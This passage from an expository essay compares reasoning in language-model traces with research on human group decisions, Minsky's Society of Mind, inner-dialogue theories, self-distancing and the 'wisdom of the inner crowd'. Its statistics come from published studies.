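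This research offers a better parallel for reasoning traces than research on personality in teams. Members of these groups dropped wrong answers and adopted the right one without having to compromise. The flat trend in reconciliation during Kim and colleagues' training experiment is therefore not evidence that argument was failing. The parallel is weaker for judging objections. None of the people in the table abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, whereas *Know When to Stop* describes reasoning traces in which this happens after an expression of doubt.

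### What two people gain by sharing confidence

Some disagreements can't be settled by argument. If two people disagree about which of two brief images contained a faint target, neither can prove they are right, but each can report how sure they are. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) gave pairs of people this kind of task. Each person first chose an image alone, and pairs who disagreed talked until they reached a joint decision.

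The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how sharply their choices changed as the target became easier to see. They found that the pairs behaved as if the two members shared their confidence and gave it equal weight. The pair's sensitivity is then at most

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

To see why, suppose each person reports the strength of their impression divided by its usual amount of noise. Both reports contain equal noise, and the signal in each is proportional to that person's sensitivity, s₁ or s₂. Adding the reports gives a signal proportional to s₁ + s₂, while the noise grows only by a factor of √2 because independent errors partly cancel.

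If s₁ belongs to the better member, the pair does better than that member alone when

(s₁ + s₂) / √2 > s₁

which means that s₂ / s₁ must be greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Suppose the better member has a sensitivity of 1. With a partner at 0.8, the pair reaches 1.8 / √2, or about 1.27, which is 27% better than the better member alone. With a partner at 0.3, it reaches only 1.3 / √2, or about 0.92, so the better member should ignore the partner. The weaker person's report is mostly noise, yet the pair counts it equally.

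In the first experiment, with 15 pairs of similar ability, the pairs did better than their better members. When the researchers secretly added noise to one person's display in another experiment, the gain disappeared, and most pairs whose members differed beyond the 0.4 line did worse than the better member. The gain also disappeared when people could share only their choices, but it remained when they got no feedback on whether their joint decisions were right.

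More recent work supports the general pattern, if not the exact threshold. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* found that talking worked best when the weaker partner had more than 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity. In *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences*, Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues (2025) asked 20 pairs to distinguish and name smells. Across all pairs, the joint answers were no better than the better member's, but pairs with more similar abilities tended to gain more. When both people were wrong at first, discussion corrected 4% of the answers in one task and none in the other. The students with the marriage problem did better, presumably because they could reason through the two possibilities for Linda, whereas people can't identify a smell by reasoning.

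The gain may not require a conversation. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, reproduced it by pairing people who never interacted and taking the more confident person's answer. This backfired when most people were wrong, because people tend to be more confident in the answer most others would give, whether or not it is true. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* adds that averaging several estimates by one person can improve on that person's best single estimate.

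Bahrami and colleagues' formula doesn't transfer well to a single trace. It depends on two people making independent errors, but the perspectives in a trace share one set of parameters, and the later ones build on what the earlier ones wrote. If two equally good observers always made the same error, adding their reports would double the noise along with the signal, and they would gain nothing. A model may also have no need to express confidence in words. Bahrami and colleagues contrast their pairs with a single brain, which can combine its own signals according to their reliability. The formula is then

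s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

This is never lower than the better signal alone. In the example with a weak partner, it gives 1.04, compared with 0.92 from sharing confidence. A language model can likewise directly use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, so any benefit from a written conversation probably comes from something else.

### How groups go wrong

A group can correct an error only if somebody challenges it. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines often went along with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong. They conformed much less often when one other person disagreed with the group. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity and that even a mistaken dissenter frees others to disagree.

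Kim and colleagues worry about a similar "echo chamber" in AI, in which models build on a misleading first claim without challenging it, as separate AI agents can also do. They expected successful reasoning models to avoid this by disagreeing more. But DeepSeek-R1's traces don't contain detectably more conflict than DeepSeek-V3's after adjustment for length.

Groups also fail by discussing the wrong information. Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and B has four, all equally important. Everyone knows B's four strengths, but each person knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each therefore prefers B, by four strengths to two. If they pooled what they knew, they would choose A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

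Groups are bad at solving hidden profiles, problems in which members must pool what they know to find the best option. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, describe a 1985 study by Stasser and Titus in which 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the information, but only 18% did when members had to pool it. People often negotiate from their initial preferences before they have exchanged the facts. When they discuss the facts, they mention shared ones more, because more people can raise them, and they favour facts that support what they already prefer.

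To test whether disagreement helps groups make decisions, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four options, arranged so that the best option was hidden. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found it. Groups that began with different preferences found it significantly more often, even when none of those preferences was right, and did better still when one member favoured the right option. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense, and partly by making it less biased.

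This finding somewhat supports the idea that a wrong objection in a trace can be useful if it leads the model to consider more. It may also explain why the number of conflicts predicts so little, since a conflict can lead to a wider discussion or to repetition of the same facts.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

Nemeth and her colleagues asked whether a group can get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to disagree. She describes two of their experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

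In the earlier one, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, and all of them favoured a low amount. To some, another member appeared to favour a high amount, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Participants who faced what they took to be sincere dissent considered both sides more evenly, while those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their own position.

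Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's view. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with identical arguments in every condition, and each participant then listed possible solutions. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones; even an advocate known to believe the assigned position had no such effect.

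In the management experiment, the "authentic" dissenter was the experimenters' accomplice, typing from a script, so the dissenter's real beliefs can't have caused the difference. It came from how the listeners understood the objection. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player because they can't change the mind of someone who is only acting. These results therefore don't clearly count against a society of thought, even though a model that writes an objection may be closer to playing a part than expressing a conviction.

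Other studies found more benefit from assigned dissent. Reviews that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite found that it improves group decisions, though they note that the added structure could be the reason. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that devil's advocacy reduced bias in how groups looked for information, but by less than genuine disagreement did. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. Nemeth and colleagues also measured a different outcome, counting the ideas individuals produced afterwards rather than testing whether a group chose correctly. Overall, the evidence suggests that assigned dissent often helps, but less reliably than genuine dissent.

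### What carries over to a single trace

A reasoning trace has no private information to pool, so it can't contain a hidden profile in the ordinary sense. This rules out one advantage of groups, but not the one Moshman and Geil found. The members of their groups all saw the same four cards but lacked the right argument about them. A model might find such an argument by writing out an objection.

A model can also fail to share what it knows in a looser sense. Its parameters contain many facts that don't affect an answer until something in the text brings them up. In the chemistry trace, the "associative expert" recalled a reaction that the "verifier" then used. This resembles a colleague contributing a fact that nobody else had mentioned, but it could equally be one person remembering something halfway through a problem. Either way, the useful thing to count would be new facts, because a model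 can repeat the same few in several voices, much as groups keep returning to what everyone knows.

It is hard to say whether the dissent in a trace is sincere. Nobody told DeepSeek-R1 to argue the other side, so its objections aren't assigned like a devil's advocate's. But there is also no separate dissenter who holds a view and might refuse to give it up. Nemeth suggests a possible answer in the Behavioral Scientist interview, where she describes an investment company whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing the case against buying it. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent", because the writers seriously consider that they may be wrong. If she is right, effort can partly replace a real opponent, which would favour objections that a model develops at length over a passing "Wait".

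The argumentative theory itself raises the most serious difficulty. According to Mercier and Sperber, a group can tolerate biased and lazy arguments because other people judge them. In a reasoning trace, one model both produces the arguments and judges them. If it reasoned like a person thinking alone, it should mostly find support for its first answer, and a longer trace should make it more confident but not more accurate.

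Mercier and Sperber think that evolution favoured reasoning that convinces other people, whereas the reward in Kim and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment depended almost entirely on reaching the right answer. Under that reward, a model can gain by abandoning a wrong answer but not by defending it. Training could therefore make a model check its own work more strictly than most people check theirs, at least where answers are as easy to check as in Countdown.

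Even with a strict judge, the perspectives in a trace lack the separate starting points that participants had in the human experiments. Trouche and colleagues' students solved the marriage problem alone before discussing it, and each member of Bahrami and colleagues' pairs chose an image before the two spoke. When they disagreed, they were comparing answers they had reached separately.

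## Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky's theory starts with parts that can't reason at all, whereas research on human groups studies what people who can already reason gain by working together. Kim and colleagues cite the theory in one sentence of their introduction, and none of their experiments tests its mechanisms. Some of those mechanisms resemble things that happen in reasoning traces, but Minsky's agents have little in common with the perspectives that Gemini identified.

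In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) tried to explain how intelligence can come from things that aren't intelligent. He proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents. Each agent does something so simple that it takes no thought, and intelligence comes from the way the agents connect.

The theory grew out of work on a robot. In the late 1960s Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave a computer a mechanical hand and a television camera so that it could stack children's blocks. Stacking them took hundreds of small programs. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), a sympathetic review from MIT, quotes Minsky's recollection that every method they tried needed help from others. The camera image was seldom enough to identify a shape, for instance, so the program also drew on what it knew about the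 objects likely to be on the table.

### A child building a tower

The book's main example is a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder has three subordinates. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put. Find uses See to locate a block, Get uses Move and Grasp to pick it up, and Put uses Move and Release to set it on top. These agents rely on others below them, down to the ones that work the muscles.

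Builder itself does no physical work. From outside, it seems to know how to make towers, but inside there are only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky calls Builder an "agent" when he means the single switch, which has no knowledge, and an "agency" when he means Builder together with everything under it, which can build a tower.

This skill depends on which agents turn on which others, so a list of the agents wouldn't explain it. Minsky compares this to a box that holds a mouse. Six boards nailed together block every way out, though no single board can confine the mouse.

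He also insists that no agent may be intelligent. Whenever an agent would have to do something complicated, he replaces it with a group of simpler agents. Otherwise, he writes, the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that turned out to have a person inside.

### When agents disagree

Children also like knocking towers down, which is the job of another agent, Wrecker. If there is nothing to smash, Wrecker may activate Builder to provide something. The two agents conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder.

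Builder and Wrecker are both under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three are under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. According to Minsky's principle of non-compromise, the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its rivals. If Builder and Wrecker stay deadlocked, Play-with-Blocks may lose control to Play-with-Dolls. If the trouble continues, Play may lose control to Sleep.

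Nothing in this process weighs the reasons for a taller tower against the reasons for a crash. Minsky thinks low-level agents know too little to negotiate, but that larger agencies might learn to. For instance, they could hold Wrecker back until one more block is added, because a taller tower makes a louder crash.

Passing control to another agent helps only if that agent is better placed to decide. Minsky illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. A child sees two identical short, wide jars with equal amounts of water, then watches someone pour the water from one into a tall, thin jar. A typical five-year-old says the tall jar has more, and a typical seven-year-old says the amounts are the same.

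Minsky explains the difference with three agents. Tall answers "more" for a taller column of water, Thin answers "less" for a thinner one, and Confined answers "the same" if nobody has added or removed any water. The younger child ranks them in that order, so Tall decides. The older child has two new managers, Appearance and History. Appearance manages Tall and Thin and gives no answer when they disagree. History then gives Confined's answer, which is correct.

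The older child may have the same three agents as the younger one, but organises them better. This is an example of what Minsky calls Papert's principle, the idea that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing skills one already has. As evidence, he reports that quite a few younger children answer correctly if the pouring happens behind a screen and someone describes it to them. They have the right idea, but the sight of the tall column overrides it.

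### Learning from success and failure

Minsky uses K-lines, short for "knowledge-lines", to explain how a mind reuses what has worked before. When someone solves a problem, a K-line attaches itself to the agents that are active at the time. Turning it on later reactivates them and partly restores the earlier state of mind. In *8.1 K-Lines*, he borrows an illustration from his student Kenneth Haase. If you repair a bicycle with red paint on your hands, every tool you use gets red marks, and next time you can take out all the red tools before you start. The scheme needs refining, because a wrench that didn't fit would also have paint on it.

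Minsky also describes agents that deal with failure. Suppressors wait until a bad idea occurs, then block the action it would lead to and force the mind to find an alternative (*27.2 Suppressors*). Censors act earlier by recognising the states of mind that usually come before the bad idea and steering thought away from them.

Censors save time but need more memory. In *27.3 Censors*, Minsky explains that the further ahead a censor acts, the more starting points it has to recognise. If each state of mind could follow from k others, a censor acting n steps ahead might have to recognise as many as

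kⁿ

states. With k = 5, that is 5 states one step ahead and 125 three steps ahead. Knowing what to avoid is therefore not enough to solve a complex problem, and a mind also needs a positive plan. Minsky adds that introspection can't detect censors, because people notice what they think much more easily than what they don't think.

The last mechanism is self-monitoring. In *6.4 B-Brains*, Minsky divides a brain into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain is connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain can stop the A-brain when it keeps repeating itself, or make it take a broader view when it gets lost in detail.

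The B-brain can do this without understanding the A-brain's task, much as a management consultant can advise a firm without knowing its trade. It can also interfere when nothing is wrong. For example, it might mistake adding up a long column of numbers for unproductive repetition and interrupt it. Minsky suggests that people experience such interruptions as boredom.

### Criticisms and replies

Minsky largely conceded the most obvious criticism of the theory, that it isn't precise enough to test. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, he writes that nobody had yet simulated the theories, partly because he hadn't specified them clearly enough and partly because older computers were too weak. Seventeen years later, Singh could still find few attempts to implement much of the book. Nobody had built the complete system, though some researchers had built on single ideas. For example, one programming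 technique derived from K-lines reuses the whole search that led to an earlier solution, including the failed branches.

Singh contrasts the theory with Soar, a rival model of the mind that Allen Newell described in *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Soar's developers looked for the smallest set of mechanisms that could support the widest range of thinking, and produced a series of working versions. Without a working version of the society of mind, it is hard to know whether the principle of non-compromise would produce sensible behaviour or make a child give up on every tower at the first internal conflict.

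The theory's looseness also makes it hard to refute. Singh reports that Michael Dyer, a reviewer of the book, proposed several other ways to build Minsky's frames, which are structures for representing a thing and whatever relates to it. If one mechanism can replace another so easily, the failure of any one of them is weak evidence against the theory as a whole.

Minsky had answered this kind of complaint in 1977, in a paper that Singh quotes. He wrote that some colleagues would "cry out for more lower-level details", but that details miss the point if machines that use them can't think. He thought the field lacked good ideas about how a mind is organised. Singh adds that the book was probably ahead of its time, because few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s worked on learning, language and perception together.

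These are fair reasons for publishing a speculative theory, but they aren't evidence that it is true. Papert's principle implies that children have the right answer available before they use it, which experimenters can check. The general claim that minds consist of simple agents is harder to test because it rules out very little.

Language models raise a different problem for Minsky's view that intelligence comes "from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". They acquire a wide range of abilities from one network design and a few general training methods, without anyone designing agents such as Find or Grasp. Training may still have produced many specialised parts inside them. If so, Minsky would be right that an intelligent system contains such parts, but wrong to think that its builders had to design them.

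### Perspectives are not agents

Both theories use the word "society" for something within one system, but the members are very different.

| | Society of mind | Society of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member | Find, Grasp, Tall | Planner, critical verifier |
| What one member can do | One simple operation | Plan, recall chemistry, find errors |
| Expertise and personality | None beyond its function | Gemini describes and scores both |
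| How members affect one another | Mostly by turning one another on and off | Through sentences |
| Response to conflict | Control passes to another agency | Objection, argument, sometimes reconciliation |
| Where to look for it | In the workings of the mind | In the written text |

Minsky argues that most pairs of agents can't communicate. Two people can usually translate between their languages because each word has many meanings, some of which overlap. The agent Add, however, can do little more than turn on Get and Put, so its signals correspond to nothing in an unrelated agent. Agencies usually interact through what Minsky calls exploitation, in which one uses another without understanding how it works. In the chemistry trace, by contrast, the critical verifier can object to the planner's comparison with benzene, but only because both use English and refer to the same molecule.

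Minsky would also have objected to using perspectives to explain a model's reasoning. In his glossary, he calls it unproductive to explain a person's behaviour by a personlike entity deeper inside, which psychologists call a homunculus. A verifier that understands chemistry and finds errors is such an entity, and if we use it to explain why a model reasons well, we still have to explain why the verifier does.

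Kim and colleagues could reply that they are answering a different question, which is why some traces reach the right answer more often than others. The arrangement of a trace's parts might explain that even if each part is already intelligent. Similarly, nobody expects research on human teams to explain how a single person thinks. This defence is reasonable, but it means Minsky's theory gives the study little support.

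An earlier version of the theory comes closer. In an unpublished draft from 1976, which Singh quotes, Minsky and Papert begin with the experience of talking to oneself. They propose that "these discussions really happen, and that the participants really 'exist'", and call them "sub-persons". Some carry knowledge, and others carry warnings about how the work is going. But even in this draft, they write that no agent has significant intelligence by itself.

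One could also argue that a perspective is a large agency seen from outside. Builder seems to know about towers but is made of many simple processes, and the same might be true of a verifier. To support this, researchers would have to find those processes in a model's activations. The closest test so far, by Herrmann and colleagues, found only weak agreement between the roles visible in the text and the corresponding directions in the activations.

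The features in Kim and colleagues' sparse autoencoder are closer in scale to Minsky's agents, since each responds to a fairly narrow pattern. But the study mostly counts which features are active, which Minsky would consider only a list of parts. Testing his theory would require showing how the features connect, for example whether a feature that responds to errors weakens the plan the model is following.

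In one respect, a reasoning model's trace fits the view of problem solving that Minsky rejected. Singh cites a 1962 statement by Newell as typical of how researchers thought at the time. Newell wanted a problem solver to be "a single personality" that explores a problem like someone walking through the countryside, carrying one context everywhere. A reasoning model also carries one context, the text so far.

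### Mechanisms with a counterpart in the traces

Although perspectives aren't agents, some of the jobs Minsky gave his mechanisms, such as managing conflict, also need doing in a reasoning trace. The quotation collection *Marvin Minsky* includes his suggestion that mechanisms for resolving conflicts could be the precursors of reasoning.

Minsky didn't expect agents in conflict to reconcile. Under his principle of non-compromise, a mind does better to drop both sides and try something else. This is another reason not to treat the flat trend in reconciliation during Kim and colleagues' training experiment as a failure.

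Singh describes the job of Minsky's managers as finding a point of view from which a conflict disappears. The chemistry trace may contain an example, because its disagreement about benzene stops mattering once the trace includes another way to form the same reactive molecule.

The trace from step 120 of the training experiment is a counterexample. If a long run of failures weakened the current approach, as the principle of non-compromise requires, the model should have tried the multiplication it needed. A B-brain should also have detected that the model kept reordering the same sum.

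Larger reasoning models show clearer signs of self-monitoring. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Wait, that's not a word" while rewriting the sentence about hatred, then continued with another wording. This looks like the work of a suppressor, which blocks a bad idea after it has occurred. Or the model may simply have learned that a correction often follows an odd word.

Minsky's censors would leave no trace in a model's written reasoning, because a model that has learned to avoid a mistake doesn't write it down and then correct it. This is a problem for any study that measures good reasoning by counting visible objections, since a model could object less as it improves. Something like this may explain why perspective shifts declined late in the training experiment.

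Monitoring can also do harm, as the addition example shows. In *3.5 Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, part of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky describes a "self-controller" that recognises when someone keeps changing their mind and so fails to carry out a plan. This kind of control seems to be missing from the traces in *Know When to Stop* where the model abandons a right answer.

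Papert's principle may be the closest match. If reasoning models mainly learn when to use skills that base models already have, as Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest, they differ from base models much as the older child with the water jars differs from the younger one. The surprise feature in the steering experiment might then work rather like a K-line, turning on a set of habits that were useful before. Kim and colleagues don't make this comparison, and their results don't show that the model stores its habits this way.

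### From one mind to several models

The plural phrase "society of minds" goes back to Minsky, who used it in the 1977 paper as the name of the theory he was developing with Papert. Despite the plural, he meant the parts of a single mind.

Language model researchers gave the phrase "society of mind" a different meaning. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Yilun Du and colleagues used "society of minds" for a method in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues named Minsky as an inspiration and built societies with up to 129 members, including large neural networks that interview one another in ordinary language.

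These systems are even further from Minsky's theory than a society of thought is. Each copy of a model in a debate can attempt the whole problem alone and explain its answer to the others, whereas Find can't build a tower or explain anything. Minsky didn't want to suggest that a mind resembles an organisation of people, so in the glossary to the 1986 book he reserves "community" for such organisations, although his 1976 draft with Papert had called the mind "a community" of agents.

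Like Minsky, Kim and colleagues place the society inside a single system, but its members are closer to the models in a debate, which can reason and argue in words.

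## One person simulating several points of view

One person can also simulate a group whose members reason and argue in words, by imagining what somebody else would say. This is closer to a reasoning trace than a human team is, because one thinker writes every part. Kim and colleagues say that people reason better when they simulate "multiple, self-distanced perspectives". They cite experiments on self-distancing, a theory about the evolution of the brain, and older theories that thought is an internal conversation. They don't cite the experiments in which one person answers the same question twice, which best measure what people gain by consulting themselves.

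### Thought as an inner conversation

Kim and colleagues attribute the "looking glass self" to both Charles Cooley and George Herbert Mead, and the "dialogic self" to Mikhail Bakhtin. With these labels, they conflate four separate theories.

Cooley, an American sociologist, described the looking-glass self in 1902. A person imagines how they appear to someone else and how that person judges them, and feels pride or shame as a result. This explains how people come to feel about themselves, but not why imagining another person would help anyone with a chemistry problem. However, Cooley wrote in the same book that much ordinary thinking is imagined conversation.

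Mead, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, held that thinking is a silent conversation with oneself. Speakers hear their own words, so they can respond to them as a listener would. In his account, children first play at being particular people, such as a parent or a shopkeeper. In organised games they then learn to keep everyone's role in mind at once, a standpoint Mead called the "generalised other". A language model resembles Mead's speaker in one respect, since each token it writes becomes part of what it reads next.

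The Russian literary theorist Bakhtin argued in his book on Dostoevsky that the novelist's characters hold independent views, which the author never overrules. He also noted that a character's speech can answer an objection nobody has made aloud. Similar replies follow "Wait" in a reasoning trace. But Bakhtin wouldn't have counted every question and answer as dialogue. He complained that Socratic dialogue declined into a catechism once teachers used it to pass on a truth they already had. Some of the question-and-answer sequences that Gemini counted may be of this kind. Bakhtin also admired Dostoevsky for leaving the argument open, whereas a trace has to end with one answer.

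The Dutch psychologist Hubert Hermans and two colleagues applied Bakhtin's idea to the self in 1992. In their theory of the dialogical self, a person can move between several positions, each with its own voice and story. Someone offered a job abroad might want it as a scientist but dread it as a parent. Their theory comes closest to a society of thought, because the voices differ in character and belong to one mind. But unlike a person's positions, which have years of history, the perspectives in a reasoning trace exist only for one problem.

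Only parts of these theories are empirical. Researchers can test Mead's account of how children learn to take roles and Cooley's claim that imagined judgements change how people feel. Bakhtin was interpreting novels, and Hermans offers a way of describing the self that would be hard to refute. None of the four predicts that people who think in several voices will get more answers right. If all thought is inner conversation, then good and bad thinkers both do it, so it can't explain the difference between them.

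### The social brain hypothesis

Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis holds that primates evolved unusually large brains because living in groups is mentally demanding. An animal in a large group has to keep track of allies, rivals and their relationships with one another. The main evidence is that primate species with a relatively large neocortex, the brain's outer layer, tend to live in larger groups. Kim and colleagues also cite computer simulations by Dávid-Barrett and Dunbar on how processing power limits group size.

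Other biologists think finding food mattered more. In 2017, DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared a larger sample of primates and found that diet predicted brain size better than measures of social life did.

Even if Dunbar is right, his hypothesis explains only why brains grew. An animal could evolve a large brain to follow the politics of its group, then use it to solve other problems in ways unrelated to conversation. The evolutionary pressure also has no direct counterpart in a language model. The closest equivalent is that models learn to predict text that people wrote to and about one another, which models can't do well without some representation of people.

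Kim and colleagues add that people who are better at working out what others think improve their team's performance. That finding comes from a 2014 paper by Engel and colleagues about people working with others, so it doesn't show that a person working alone benefits from imagining a team.

### Stepping back from a problem

The psychologists Ethan Kross and Igor Grossmann tested whether people reason better when they look at their own problems from a distance. In one of their 2012 experiments, people looking for work during a recession thought about their career prospects. In the other, voters thought about what would happen if their candidate lost an upcoming election. Those who took a distanced view more often recognised the limits of their knowledge and accepted that events might turn out differently. Voters who took this view were also more willing to join a bipartisan group.

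In 2014 Grossmann and Kross found that people reasoned more wisely about a partner's infidelity when the betrayed person was a friend than when it was themselves, but the gap disappeared when they considered their own case from a distance. Later work by the same research group has found the effect on wise reasoning again. In 2021 Grossmann and others reported two preregistered experiments, one lasting a month and the other a week, in which people who wrote about their experiences in the third person came to reason more wisely about conflicts.

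These experiments scored people on qualities such as humility and openness to other viewpoints, with no correct answer to compare against. A 2018 paper by Sun and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues also cite, comes closer to measuring accuracy. It reports that self-distancing reduces a bias in how people weigh probabilities.

Self-distancing also seems to work by loosening a person's attachment to their own side. A model solving a Countdown puzzle has no career or marriage at stake. It may stick with its first idea for other reasons, such as the influence of its earlier text, but these experiments don't show whether changing viewpoint would help with that. A person can also take a distanced view without any argument between viewpoints, by replacing one with another.

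### Asking the same person twice

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) measured accuracy directly. They asked people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants then had to make a second, different guess at each question, either immediately or three weeks later. They did not know in advance that they would be asked again.

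For *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues registered their plan and analysis in advance, then repeated the experiment with psychology students in Belgium. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better. The effect size is how much averaging improved on the first guess, divided by how much that improvement varied between people.

| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Effect size |
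|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 0.28 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 0.47 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 0.40 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 0.34 |

In all four groups the second guess was worse than the first, but the average of the two was better than either, so the second guess must have contained some information that the first lacked. Averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by about 8% in both immediate groups. Two other attempts at the immediate version, one of them unpublished, found gains of about 4% and 2%, and the 2% gain wasn't statistically significant.

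The benefit of waiting is less certain. Vul and Pashler's participants gained more over their first guess after a three-week delay, but the students in Belgium gained about as much with a delay (50 points) as without one (48 points). When the gain is measured against the second guess instead, delay had a clear benefit in the replication and no significant one in the original data. Steegen and colleagues conclude that the question needs more research.

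#### Assuming the first guess was wrong

A second guess might be more useful if people looked for reasons to doubt the first. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of the students then guessed again. The others saw their first guesses and had to assume that these were wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether each guess was too early or too late, and guess again on that basis.

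| What the researchers averaged with the first guess | Reduction in error | Effect size | Guesses on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated guess | 0.3 percentage points | 0.12 | 7.9% |
| The same person's guess after assuming an error | 4.1 percentage points | 0.53 | 13.6% |
| Another person's first guess | 7.1 percentage points | 0.86 | 17.6% |

By this measure, arguing against oneself helped a little over half as much as asking someone else. Of the 50 students who tried it, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

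The last column helps explain the gains. If both guesses are too late, their average is too late as well, but if one is late and the other early, the errors partly cancel. Let e be the error of the first guess, counted as positive, and d the error of the second. The average has an error of (e + d)/2, which is smaller than e in size when

−3e < d < e

Suppose the true value is 100 and a person's first guess is 110. A second guess of 80 is twice as far from the truth, so replacing the first guess with it would make the estimate worse, but averaging the two gives 95, which is closer than 110. If the second guess is 70, the average is 90, which is no closer than 110. An objection can therefore be quite wrong and still improve an estimate if it errs in the other direction and the person averages the two.

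The two groups of students had different incentives. Those told to assume an error knew that only the better of their two guesses would count towards a prize, which rewards bold guessing. Herzog and Hertwig therefore had another group guess again under the same rule, but without being told to assume an error, and it gained only 0.7 points.

Critics raised a more serious objection to how the experiment measured accuracy. The main measure was each student's median improvement over 40 questions. People who simply guess again often repeat the same number, and the median stays at or near zero for anyone who repeats many answers. When the critics used measures that don't depend on the number of repeated answers, they found no advantage for the special instructions. They accepted that averaging two guesses helps, but disputed whether self-contradiction adds anything. The added benefit of self-contradiction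 matters most for a society of thought, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for averaging.

### Why a second person helps more

Most studies have found that averaging one person's guesses improves accuracy less than averaging guesses from different people. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* describes the two benefits as similar, but the first as smaller. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth of another person's opinion, and one made three weeks later about a third.

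The reason is that one person's errors tend to resemble one another. Suppose n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The formula reduces to σ²/n when the errors are unrelated (r = 0) and to σ² when they are identical (r = 1), in which case averaging does not reduce the variance. The table shows how much of a single estimate's variance remains in other cases.

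| Correlation of errors | Two estimates | Five estimates | Unlimited estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50σ² | 0.20σ² | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65σ² | 0.44σ² | 0.30σ² |
| 0.6 | 0.80σ² | 0.68σ² | 0.60σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.95σ² | 0.92σ² | 0.90σ² |

With a correlation of 0.6, five estimates do less good than two independent ones, and no number of further estimates can reduce the variance below 0.60σ². The formula also leaves out any error that everyone shares, such as a general tendency to guess too low, which averaging can't remove at all. (The diversity prediction theorem describes the same trade-off for one particular set of guesses.)

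*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) tested this outside the laboratory. A Dutch casino chain had offered visitors €100,000 for the closest guess at the number of small objects in a large container shaped like a champagne glass. Over three years the contests drew about 1.2 million guesses, and many people entered more than once.

Averaging ten guesses from one person was slightly less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people. Averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Part of this benefit came from learning, since later guesses were better. With learning removed, the range fell to 1.46 to 1.57 people.

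The correlation formula gives nearly the same result. Van Dolder and van den Assem divided a person's error into a lasting personal bias and random noise that changes from guess to guess, and found that the bias had about twice the variance of the noise. Two guesses by the same person share the bias but not the noise, so their correlation r is 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. Averaging an unlimited number of one person's guesses would therefore leave a variance of 0.67σ², the same as averaging one guess each from 1.5 independent people.

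People in the casino data gained more by waiting. Two guesses by the same person had a correlation above 0.8 when made at the same time, but about 0.5 when made several weeks apart. The players chose when to guess again and were free to talk to one another, so the delay may not have caused all of the difference. But forgetting is a plausible reason, because a person who no longer remembers the first guess has to work out the second afresh.

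#### The perspectives in a trace

The perspectives in a reasoning trace should have highly correlated errors because they share parameters and text. Unlike the casino's visitors, who could forget their first guess, a model still has its first guess in the text when it makes the next one. If the correlation between errors (r) were 0.9, averaging five perspectives would leave 92% of the error variance of a single perspective.

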